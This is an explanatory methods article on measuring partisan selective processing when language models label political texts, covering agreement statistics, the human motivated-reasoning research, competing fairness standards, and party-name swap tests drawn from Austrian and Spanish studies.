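# Detecting and measuring partisan selective processing in language model outputs

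## What selective processing is, and what political content coding involves

Political content coding means assigning labels or scores to political texts under written rules, so that researchers can count and compare them. A coder, either a person or a language model, might record whether a manifesto sentence favours immigration, how warmly a broadcast portrays a candidate, or whether a post is uncivil. Selective processing is a fault in which the coder judges content differently depending on whether it agrees with the coder's own political side or an assigned one. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people for decades. In *Embracing Dialectic Intersubjectivity*, Kang, Thorson and colleagues (2025) looked for it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by giving the model partisan identities and having it score cable news.

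The sentence "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", from the literature on Austrian election manifestos, shows how the fault can arise. A coder has to decide whether its stance on immigration is positive, negative, or neither, and the wording gives little basis for choosing. If the sentence begins "We Greens", a coder who knows Austrian politics may take "modern" to mean open and mark it positive. If it begins with the name of the far-right Freedom Party, the same coder may take "objective" as a polite word for strict and mark it negative. The label here depends on the party name, which is a cue, meaning information about who is speaking or being discussed.

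Two coders can also disagree about the same version of a sentence. If it is attributed to the Greens, a Green voter may code it as a positive stance while a Freedom Party voter sees boilerplate and codes it as unclear. If it is attributed to the Freedom Party, the two may swap judgments. A shift is selective processing if it depends on which party the coder supports, whereas a shift that both coders share comes from the cue.

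### From codebook to data

The written rules, called the codebook, define each label and explain how to apply it. For the immigration task, a codebook might define a sentence as positive if it supports admitting more immigrants or widening their rights, negative if it supports restriction, and unclear otherwise. A thorough codebook also specifies whether coders may use what they know about the speaker; otherwise, each coder decides this privately.

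Coding turns texts into a table with one labeled row per text. A researcher uses the table to compute, for example, the share of positive sentences for each party in each election. Selective processing is worse than random error here because random mistakes make comparisons between parties less precise, while mistakes that depend on the party can create a difference that is not in the texts or hide one that is.

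Prompting a model to code mostly means giving it the codebook's instructions and the text and asking for a label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this with 200 manifesto statements on immigration, including the sentence above, using the instructions given to ten human coders in an earlier experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer. They submitted each statement in a fresh session so that no answer could influence the next. They set the temperature, which governs the randomness of a model's output, to zero, repeated every run ten times, and took the majority label. Each human coder had seen a statement once, with a randomly chosen party name or none. Each model coded every statement in all five versions, which is an advantage of auditing a machine, because in a fresh session it has no memory of the other four. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama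 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all now several generations old.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually defend their labels by showing that independent coders agree. The common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between coders and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

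Suppose two coders label ten sentences as positive or negative. They agree that four are positive and four are negative, and they disagree on the other two, so observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of all twenty will differ. The pool holds ten of each kind, so whichever label is drawn first, ten of the remaining nineteen differ from it, and the chance is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

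If the coders instead agree on positive for eight sentences and disagree on the other two, raw agreement is still 80%, but the pool holds eighteen positive labels and two negative ones, and two labels drawn at random from it differ only 19% of the time. Alpha falls to about −0.06. The coders have shown no ability to tell negative sentences from positive ones, which can't be seen from the raw percentage. For ordered labels or numerical scores, the same formula can give large disagreements more weight than small ones.

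Vallejo Vera and Driggers follow the convention that an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67, such as the 0.62 in the first example, is too low to support inferences from the labels.

For detecting selective processing, though, alpha has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't show which way coders disagree. In the first example, alpha is 0.62 whether the two disputed sentences came from the same party or different ones, and regardless of which coder was more generous. Second, alpha can be high because coders share a slant. Kang and colleagues use the phrase "reliable invalidity" for consistent measurement that misses part of what a text means to its readers, and coders with similar views can easily produce it. A single model run repeatedly is an extreme case. In the Austrian test, the Llama models' codes were almost identical from run to run, with alphas close to 1, while Llama 3.1's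 alpha against the human coders averaged 0.56.

### The human research

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, distinguish several points at which partisan bias affects how people handle information. People choose news that suits their side, which researchers call selective exposure. They also remember such information better and evaluate it more favorably. A model that receives a text to code does not choose what to read, so selective exposure does not apply, and the research on evaluation is what applies to coding.

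Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic experiment on selective processing in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding the opposite. The studies used different methods, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. After reading a description of the methods and some criticisms, the students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results beside those of their own near-exact replication, which they ran online with 118 people in 2014.

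| Mean rating of how well the study was done | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people on each side of an issue thought better of the study that agreed with them, and called this biased assimilation. Edwards and Smith (1996) later found part of the mechanism in two experiments. People spend longer scrutinising an argument against their beliefs, work harder to refute it, and then judge it to be weaker.

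The 1979 paper also made the more famous claim that reading mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. This claim has held up badly. Guess and Coppock point out that every student read the same mixture, so the design had no control condition. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. The difference in how the two camps rated the evidence has survived, and it is relevant to content coding because coders also rate texts.

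In the hostile media effect, people on opposing sides each see the same coverage as biased against them, which looks at first like the reverse of biased assimilation. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of network news about the 1982 massacre in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students' ratings averaged 2.9 and pro-Arab students' ratings averaged 6.7.

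The students also estimated the programmes' content, in effect coding it from memory without a codebook. Pro-Arab viewers reported that 42% of references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli viewers reported 16% and 57%. When Vallone and colleagues controlled statistically for these perceptions, the two groups still disagreed about fairness, so they apparently differed both in what they saw and in the standard they applied to it. The effect did not appear in earlier pilot studies, which used articles about Carter and Reagan and readers who mostly did not care much.

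Two details of the Beirut study matter for auditing a coder. First, a partisan coder may score a text as more hostile to its own side than it is, so a test that looks only for scores that are too favorable to that side will miss this error. Second, the 49 students who called themselves neutral or mixed gave answers closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues declined to conclude that the pro-Israeli group was therefore right. The neutral students could have had leanings of their own, and the better-informed among them stood midway between the two groups. A coder without a declared side can therefore serve as a point of comparison, but its accuracy has to be checked separately.

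It is less certain why people do this than that they do it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separated two goals a reasoner can have: to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, and to reach a particular one. On her account, people with the second goal search memory for beliefs and rules that would justify their preferred conclusion to a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that the search is one-sided, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot justify it. Kunda also presents the rival explanation, which does not involve motivation. It holds that people with different prior beliefs find different things plausible, and much of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits it as well.

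### Whether left and right are equally biased

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants. All used what they call matched information, in which participants judge materials that are as similar as possible except that one version suits their politics and the other does not. The average bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.245. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is not a meaningful difference.

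Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion. They argued that the original experimenters had chosen their issues and materials for other purposes and in ways that tended to avoid differences between the camps, so the sample of topics favoured a finding of no difference. They also denied that the measured effect was irrational, since a person with well-founded beliefs should doubt a study that contradicts them. Finally, they held that it makes no sense to speak of bias without a standard of accuracy.

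Ditto and colleagues (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered a range of topics, from gun control to tax policy, and that few were designed to compare left and right. On rationality, they relied on Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence. The prior may properly affect what a person believes after reading a study, but the theorem does not specify how to judge the study's quality. Someone who judged quality only by agreement with the prior could never learn anything. They had therefore excluded experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterwards.

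The reply is convincing for ratings of a study's methods, where the result should not matter. It is weaker for studies in the pool in which people judge a policy after learning which party backs it, because a party's backing can be real evidence of what a vague proposal will mean in practice. The Austrian sentence has the same ambiguity. Baron and Jost's demand for a standard of accuracy also applies to coding, because an experiment that changes only the politics of a text can show that the label changes but not which label was correct. Ditto and colleagues say that their results do not settle the wider debate about symmetry. An auditor should not assume in advance that a model's errors will be equal on both sides, or that they will fall on one.

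### A definition without motives

Selective processing in a language model is best defined without reference to motives, because associations in the training text are enough to produce it. If a party's name appears mostly alongside restrictive policies in that text, a model can interpret a sentence that names the party as restrictive even when it isn't.

Some direct evidence also weighs against applying the human theory to models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave the materials from four political experiments, with no assigned persona, to ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-8B. The human experiments had pushed people towards accuracy or towards their party's position. Across experimental conditions, the models' opinions tracked the human ones weakly or not at all; the highest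 correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on one study. Several models gave too few usable answers for a comparison, including Claude 4.5 Haiku on all four studies. Most of the models are small and well behind the strongest of late 2026, and they were asked to give opinions rather than code texts. The result is a reason not to assume that models have human-like motives, but it does not show that they code even-handedly.

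A usable definition therefore refers only to labels. A model processes selectively when its labels shift relative to a comparison coder's by different amounts on congruent and incongruent content. Content is congruent if it favours the side the model leans towards or has been assigned, and incongruent if it opposes that side.

The table below uses invented scores to distinguish selective processing from two similar patterns. Two coders rate how favourably news passages portray a Democratic candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10. The audited coder sides with the Democrats, and the comparison coder is nonpartisan. If every cue were removed, both would give the favourable passages a 7 and the hostile ones a 3.

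| Pattern | Coder | Favourable passages (congruent) | Hostile passages (incongruent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lean | Audited | 8 | 4 |
| | Comparison | 7 | 3 |
| | *Gap* | *+1* | *+1* |
| Use of cues | Audited | 8 | 2 |
| | Comparison | 8 | 2 |
| | *Gap* | *0* | *0* |
| Interaction | Audited | 9 | 3 |
| | Comparison | 7 | 3 |
| | *Gap* | *+2* | *0* |

A lean is an overall tendency towards one side, whatever the text. Here it adds a point to every passage's score, so the candidate looks better than he should but the contrast between passages is unchanged. When coders use cues, both notice which outlet a passage comes from and shift their scores towards what they expect of that outlet. This may be an error or good sense, depending on the codebook, but it is unrelated to the coder's side. In an interaction, the size of the shift depends on congruence, and only this is selective processing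 in the strict sense. It is measured as the gap on congruent content minus the gap on incongruent content, which is 2 here and 0 for the other two patterns. A real coder can show all three patterns at once.

The choice of comparison coder can make the calculation misleading. A coder that worked blind, with the outlets' names removed, would score 7 and 3. Compared with it, an audited coder that merely used cues would show gaps of +1 and −1, which looks like an interaction. A partisan of the other side can mislead too. If a Republican coder exaggerated its own congruent content, it would give the favourable passages 7 and the hostile ones 1. The Democratic coder's scores of 9 and 3 would then be two points higher in both columns, so two selective coders would produce the same pattern as a constant lean.

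On a scale without a political direction, such as the quality of a study or the civility of a post, comparing two opposed partisans is enough to detect selective processing. A coder who favours their own side scores its items higher or the other side's items lower, while a uniform difference between coders reflects only strictness. The 1979 death-penalty ratings are an example. Supporters preferred the pro-deterrence study by 3.1 points and opponents preferred the other by 1.8, so the interaction is 3.1 − (−1.8), or 4.9 points.

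Whether content is congruent depends on the coder's political side, so that side must be known first. In the death-penalty experiment, students stated their views in a survey before they saw any evidence. An auditor can establish a model's side in two ways. One is to assign a persona in the prompt, an identity such as a Republican voter. The finding then describes the model in that role and may not hold for the default coder, which is the same model given the task without a persona. The other is to measure the default coder's lean with a separate test, such as a political questionnaire, before looking at its labels. Inferring the lean from the labels themselves is circular. If an auditor sees a model score Republican texts harshly, infers that it leans left, and then cites those scores as proof of selective processing, the auditor has used one observation twice and has not ruled out that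 the texts themselves were harsh.

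## Deciding what equal treatment of the parties requires

A measurement of selective processing shows how far two coders differ, but not what a fair coder would have done. An auditor needs a standard of fairness, and needs it before looking at any results, because the same labels can pass one reasonable standard and fail another. There are four serious candidates:

1. The coder gives a text the same label whoever is speaking.
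2. The coder makes errors at the same rates for each party.
3. The coder relies on cues as much as trained human coders do, and no more.
4. The coder reports how each political community reads the text, instead of giving one label for everyone.

Much of the disagreement between them is about whether a coder should use the speaker's name.

### Why a cue can be good evidence

"We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat of removal. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) use this sentence in *LLMs as annotators*, the published version of their Austrian test, to argue that a party cue can make labels more valid. A reader who knows that the speaker belongs to a left-wing party has good reason to expect help, and ignoring the speaker discards that information. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) concluded in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding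 of Political Texts* that their ten human coders also relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous.

The models in the Austrian test (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all now old) also seem to have used the names as information about where parties stand. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects than immigration, the models' labels no longer differed systematically by party. A party's name apparently matters most on subjects where readers already expect the parties to differ.

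The argument depends on those expectations being correct, and a researcher can't easily check them. Nobody outside the developer can read through a model's training data, and the expectations may change when the developer updates the model. Even if they are accurate, they describe what a party usually means, while the coder has to label what it meant in a particular case.

### An example in numbers

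In a hypothetical example, two parties use the phrase "orderly migration" equally often, but party A uses it to mean restriction 80% of the time and party B 30% of the time. A coder must label each use as restrictive or not, and nothing else in the text indicates which meaning is intended.

With 100 uses by each party, 80 of A's and 30 of B's are restrictive, for a total of 110 out of 200. A blind coder, who does not know the speaker, does best by always choosing "restrictive", and is right 110 times. A coder who follows the party label calls all of A's uses restrictive and none of B's, and is right 150 times, on 80 of A's uses and 70 of B's.

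| | Party A, restrictive | Party B, restrictive | Gap | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True meaning | 80% | 30% | 50 points | |
| Blind coder | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 55% |
| Coder following the party label | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 75% |

Both coders misstate the gap between the parties by 50 points, in opposite directions. The second coder is clearly better at labelling single sentences but no better at measuring that gap.

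A third coder could record a probability instead of a label, giving 0.8 to each use by party A and 0.3 to each use by party B. The averages would then show the true gap of 50 points, but the coder would have got that gap from its prior knowledge of the parties rather than from the texts. If party B came to mean restriction in 60% of its uses of the phrase, the true gap would fall to 20 points, but this coder would still report 50, and a study of whether the parties are converging would miss the change. The main danger of allowing cues in research that compares parties is that part of the reported difference comes from the coder's own expectations.

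### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether partisans who judge the same material differently are protecting their side or reasoning from different beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two standard experimental designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as having reached a congenial or an uncongenial conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to a congenial or an uncongenial source. Both designs are meant to change only what a participant would like to be true, but Tappin and colleagues object that they also change other things that affect reasoning. A difference in judgments therefore does not show that motivation caused it.

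Prior beliefs are the most important of those other things. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a policy works, and thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the answer right 90% of the time, and a worthless one 50% of the time. If the study reports that the policy works, Bayes' theorem raises the reader's confidence that it is sound from 50% to about 60%. If it reports that the policy fails, that confidence falls to about 34%. A reader who is 80% confident that the policy fails would show the reverse pattern. The two readers would look like the two camps in the 1979 death-penalty experiment, even if neither cared whether their own belief turned out to be right.

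Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, works through the same objection for several well-known experiments. One of them, by Kahan and colleagues, resembles content coding. Liberals and conservatives judged whether protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and their answers about identical behaviour depended on whether the protest was described as anti-abortion or pro-gay-rights. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that people on one's own side behave better. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly find the climate research equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

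The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that the prior beliefs are products of motivation. Williams answers that this may be true, but the experiments can't show it because they contain no information about where participants' beliefs came from. He instead defends motivated reasoning by arguing that partisans unconsciously act as press secretaries for their party, and that this explains the whole range of findings better than beliefs alone do.

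Newer experiments try to separate the effects of beliefs and desires directly. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) first asked people for the median of their beliefs about a factual question, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the answer was higher, or lower, than that number. Since each person considered the two messages equally likely, neither gave a reason to trust or distrust the source. People still gave more credence to messages that suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and gun laws. In an experiment described in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured participants' beliefs about a policy separately from their support for it, and hid a study's results from some of them. Both beliefs and desires contributed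 to biased ratings of the study's methods.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. Seeing a party's endorsement before the arguments about a ballot proposition, rather than after, should change how a motivated reader judges those arguments but should make no difference to a rational one. In the first experiment, endorsements had more than twice the effect of a favourable argument, but their timing made no difference. The second experiment had no party endorsements, and participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, stated willingness to vote for the proposition was about 7% higher among those arguing for it than among those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12%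 when they learned their side beforehand.

Thaler's result is hard to explain by prior beliefs, so the objection does not rule out motivated reasoning. But it weakens any inference from a party-cue experiment alone. The first of Little and Nunnari's experiments suggests that people who are only evaluating a text may use party names largely as information.

For an auditor, whether a model has motives matters less than whether its use of priors is acceptable. Baron and Jost disagreed with Ditto and colleagues about whether people's use of priors is acceptable. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that experiments cannot settle the question, since they can show which rule people follow but not which one they ought to follow. They add that even if it is rational for individuals to be harder on unwelcome evidence, doing so causes trouble for society because people then cannot agree on what the evidence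 is. Similarly, the labels in a dataset can each be a sensible guess and still add up to a misleading comparison, as they do in the migration example.

### The case for each standard

One standard is to give a text the same label whoever speaks. This keeps expectations about a party out of the data, at least those its name would trigger. It is also the easiest standard to test, because an auditor can run a swap test, changing the name and leaving the text alone, without knowing which label is correct.

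The best evidence against the usual worry, that coders who do not know the speaker will lose too much information, comes from *Crowd-sourced text analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016). Experts coded 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos in their original order and then, about a year later, in random order without being told which manifesto each came from. They could still see two sentences on either side. Errors on single sentences largely averaged out, so the two rounds' estimates of party positions had correlations of 0.98, even though the experts who coded the 1987 and 1997 manifestos disagreed about even the policy area of some 65% of sentences.

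This result is encouraging for whole manifestos, but less so for a single ambiguous phrase, where every error can go the same way, as in the migration example. The correlation of 0.98 is also a weak check on the size of a party gap, because it would be the same if blind coding had shrunk all the distances between parties by a third. However, Benoit and colleagues report that the estimates themselves did not change substantively.

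A coder can pass a swap test, in which changing the party's name doesn't change the labels, and still treat parties unequally. If one party calls for restriction openly and another uses euphemisms, a coder who can't see the party names will catch more of the first party's restrictive sentences, making the second party look more moderate than it is.

**Equal error rates.** Here the auditor compares labels with the truth, separately for each party. The hit rate, H, is the share of restrictive sentences that the coder labels restrictive, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of other sentences that it labels restrictive. If a party's true share of restrictive sentences is p, the coder will report:

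reported share = Hp + F(1 − p) = F + (H − F)p

When both parties have the same H and F, the F term cancels when one party's reported share is subtracted from the other's, so the reported gap is (H − F) times the true gap. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the reported shares in the migration example would be 76% and 41%. The reported gap would be 35 points instead of 50, but it would have the right direction, and a researcher who knows H and F could recover the true gap.

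Unequal error rates can produce a reported gap between parties that do not differ. If half of each party's sentences are restrictive and the hit rate is 90% for both, false alarm rates of 30% for party A and 10% for party B produce reported restrictive shares of 60% and 50%. Equal error rates are therefore the most relevant standard for comparing parties.

Equal hit and false alarm rates are not enough, though. The blind coder in the migration example has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100% for both parties, so it passes, but its labels contain no information. An auditor should therefore also require H to be well above F. The auditor should also specify which errors must be equal, because comparing overall error rates can give the opposite result. On that measure the blind coder fails badly, since it is wrong on 20% of A's sentences and 70% of B's. The coder that follows the party label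 is wrong on 20% and 30%, which looks nearly fair, even though its hit rate is 100% for A and zero for B.

Estimating the rates for each party requires a large enough human-labeled sample, and human labels are an imperfect substitute for the truth.

Equal treatment could mean that a model relies on party cues as much as human coders do. Many projects use a model to extend a dataset that human coders started. If the model relied on party names more or less than they did, the effect of switching coders could be mistaken for a change in the parties. Human coding also provides a benchmark when nobody can establish what a speaker meant.

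The four models in the Austrian test did not meet this standard. Party names shifted the human coders' labels only for the Greens and the Freedom Party, at the two ends of the spectrum, but they also shifted the models' labels for the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right People's Party. When a statement was labelled negative without a party name, the models almost always labelled it negative with the Freedom Party's name too, compared with 80% of the time for the human coders. Part of that gap may come from the design, because each person saw only one version of a statement and the human figure therefore includes disagreement between people. GPT-4o also agreed with the human coders more on statements carrying the Social Democrats' name (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than on those carrying the Freedom Party's (0.37).

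Requiring a model to match human coders tests whether it continues their practice more than whether it treats the parties fairly. If the original coders stereotyped a party, a model that passes will do so too.

**A separate reading for each community.** Some labels describe a reaction, so whether a post is insulting or a broadcast is hostile can depend on the audience, as it did for the two camps in the Beirut study. Kang and colleagues argue for keeping each community's readings separate, because a single label can hide the disagreement a researcher wants to study. Under this standard, a difference between Democratic and Republican coders is a result, and the audit has to check whether each set of labels matches how actual members of that party read the material. The standard is a poor fit for questions of fact, such as whether a manifesto proposes a cap on asylum claims, because one community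 may have misread the text.

### Matching the standard to the research question

The choice follows from what the labels are supposed to measure.

| Research question | Main standard | What the coder knows about the speaker | Meaning to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the parties' texts say? | Same label whoever speaks | Nothing | Stated |
| How far apart are the positions the parties intend to convey? | Equal error rates | Whatever makes the rates most nearly equal on a gold sample | Implied |
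| Has a party changed since people coded its earlier texts? | Same cue use as the earlier coders | What those coders knew | As in the original codebook |
| How do different voters understand a text? | Separate readings | What those voters would know | As each group understands it |

The second row is the hardest to satisfy. Blind coding is the safer starting point there, because its errors do not come from expectations about the named party. An auditor should allow the party's name only if a gold sample from the same period shows that including it makes the error rates more equal, and higher accuracy alone is not enough.

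The codebook should state what the coder may know and which meaning counts, because these choices determine which labels are correct. In the migration example, the figures of 80% and 30% describe what the parties implied. If the codebook covers only stated meaning and allows the label "unclear", that label is correct for all 200 uses of "orderly migration", and the 50-point gap disappears. A blind coder who applies it every time makes no errors.

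For stated meaning, the rule might read, "Code only what the words say. Choose *unclear* if a reader who did not know the speaker could not tell whether the sentence supports restriction." For implied meaning, it might read, "Code what the speaker most probably meant. You may use the party's name and the two sentences on either side, but no other knowledge of the party." The second rule also needs a line for cases where the name and the words conflict, for example that clear wording always takes precedence.

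Writing the rule down is not enough with a language model. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their four models to disregard the party, the names still affected the labels, and the effect for the two left-of-centre parties was slightly stronger than under the original instructions. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but a researcher who wants blind coding should remove the names from the text. Other clues can also identify a speaker. Before adding their own party names, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed gender-sensitive language, which in German can hint at a party's politics, and references to neighbouring sentences. The codebook should list what the researcher removes, so that someone repeating the study gives the coder the same text.

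## Changing the party, politician or source while the text stays the same

In a swap test, an auditor has the model label the same text several times, changing only the name attached to it, and counts how many labels change. Because the wording stays the same, differences between the parties' texts cannot cause these changes.

### Running the test

1. Draw texts at random from the material that the project will code, and set aside those that no informed reader would believe under one of the names.
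2. Write one version of each text for every name and one without a name, and change nothing else.
3. Submit each version in a fresh session, with the project's own codebook and settings.
4. Repeat every run several times and take the majority label for each version.
5. Compare the versions of each text with one another and count the changes in each direction.

It is hard to keep a text plausible under every name. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,075 X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties under each of the three names and under none. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b played 791 personas and recorded whether each would support the post. But a post that speaks for the government fits only Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. A keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and it missed more such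 cases than it caught.

The Austrian immigration statements have the same problem. The German originals, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer list in their online appendix, include demands to immediately abolish the special rights of Turkish citizens and to create a state secretariat for the return of foreigners. Few Austrians would believe that either demand came from the Greens. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) screened their sentences for this problem in advance. For example, they rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the IMF director because the title does not fit other politicians.

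The texts that pass screening are vaguer on average, and names matter most for vague texts, so the effect measured on them will probably be larger than the effect in the whole corpus. An auditor should report what share of the texts passed.

Including a version that names no party lets an auditor separate the effect of a particular party from the effect of naming any party. In a second set of Austrian statements, on less divisive subjects, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled statements "negative" more often when a party was named, whichever party it was, while GPT-4o did so less often. An auditor who had compared only one party with the version that named none would have mistaken this for a bias about that party.

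The Spanish results show why this matters for measuring the size of an effect. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), the names of Sánchez and of Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the centre-right leader, each lowered support for a post by 0.10 on average. The name of Santiago Abascal, leader of the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. About half of Abascal's penalty therefore also applies to the other two leaders. An invented party is a useful extra control because its name has no political history.

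The model also has to recognise the names for a result of zero to be informative. Yeste and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b twenty times about each leader and about three control names, two of them invented and one an opaque code. It named each leader's party correctly every time and never reported recognising a control name. A model might fail this check for a local councillor or a new party.

Each version of a text needs a fresh session because a model given both in one session may detect the swap and repeat its first label to stay consistent, which would hide the effect. Yeste and colleagues put ten posts into each call, all under the same name. This takes fewer calls, but a post's rating can depend on the other nine.

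Auditors can repeat a run without changing anything to measure how often the labels change anyway. Even at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels for the Austrian statements had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.78 across ten runs. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also tested temperatures of 1 and 1.25. The labels varied more and the results differed between models, but the party effects generally kept their direction.

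### Counting the changes

Suppose an auditor asks a model to label 300 posts as civil or uncivil, once with party A's name and once with party B's. The label stays the same for 276 posts. Another 18 are labeled uncivil only under A's name, and 6 only under B's. The net shift is (18 − 6)/300, or 4 percentage points against party A.

The 276 unchanged posts contain no information about direction, so the test uses only the other 24. If the model treated the two names alike, each of these changes would be equally likely to go against A or against B. The chance that 18 or more of the 24 would go against A is then about 0.011. Doubling this to allow for an equally large shift against B gives a p-value of about 0.02. This procedure is the exact McNemar test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from 1 to 7 points.

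Comparing only the totals would discard most of this information. If the model labels 114 posts uncivil under both names, its totals are 132 under A's name and 120 under B's. Treating these as results from two independent samples of 300 posts gives a p-value of about 0.32, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the name makes no difference. The paired test is more sensitive because each post serves as its own control.

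The auditor should report the total number of changes as well as the net shift. If 15 of 300 labels changed in each direction, the net shift would be zero even though a tenth of the labels differed between the two versions. The auditor can tell whether this is a cue effect or ordinary instability by checking how many labels differ between two runs of the same version.

An analysis that treats ten runs of the same 300 posts as 3,000 independent observations will produce p-values that are far too small. Five versions of each text allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one of them may well look significant by chance unless the auditor chooses the main comparison in advance or corrects for the number of tests. A null result from a small sample is weak evidence of equal treatment. With 300 posts and changes as frequent as in this example, the test would miss a true shift of 4 points about one time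 in three.

### The Austrian statements, coded by people and by models

In the experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, the ten coders produced 2,000 labels for the 200 immigration statements. The statement about a "modern and objective" policy came from the Greens, and the original begins "Wir Grüne" ("We Greens"). In the replication by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each produced 1,000 labels, one for each version of each statement.

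Both experiments use a regression for ordered labels. It places each statement on a hidden scale from hostile to welcoming, and two cut points divide the scale into negative, neutral and positive. The table shows how far a party's name moves a statement up or down this scale compared with the version without a name, in log-odds, the unit of logistic regression. "Statement effects" means that the regression gives each statement its own starting position on the scale.

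| Party name | Ten people, with statement effects | Four models, without statement effects | Four models, with statement effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 0.56 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −0.72 | −2.77 |

The percentages in the published article come from the regression without statement effects. The Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely and a negative one 10.9 points less likely. The Social Democrats' name made a positive label 6.7 points more likely. The Freedom Party's name made a positive label 15.9 points less likely and a negative one 17.2 points more likely. The effect of the People's Party's name is statistically significant only when the regression includes statement effects.

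### Why one effect is both 13.9 and 45.6 points

The 2024 preprint by Vallejo Vera and Driggers also gives a much larger figure for the Greens. When the regression includes statement effects, the Greens' name makes a positive label 45.6 points more likely. Both figures come from the same labels and can be reproduced from the published coefficients.

In the regression with statement effects, the upper cut point is 1.78. For a statement in the middle of the scale, the chance of a positive label without a party name is 1/(1 + e^1.78), or 14%. The Greens' name adds 2.19, raising the chance to 1/(1 + e^(1.78 − 2.19)), or 60%, an increase of about 46 percentage points. Without statement effects, the cut point is 0.33 and the name adds 0.56, so the chance rises from 42% to 56%, an increase of 14 points.

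The larger figure, 45.6, applies to a statement in the middle of the scale. Without a party name, that statement has a 77% chance of a neutral label, which leaves a lot of room for a name to change it. Most of the 200 statements are clearer. The regression without statement effects implies that only about a quarter of the nameless versions received a neutral label, and a party's name seldom changes the label of a statement that plainly welcomes or rejects immigrants. Researchers can therefore use the 13.9 to estimate how many extra positive labels a dataset will contain, and the 45.6 to estimate how easily a name changes the label of a borderline statement.

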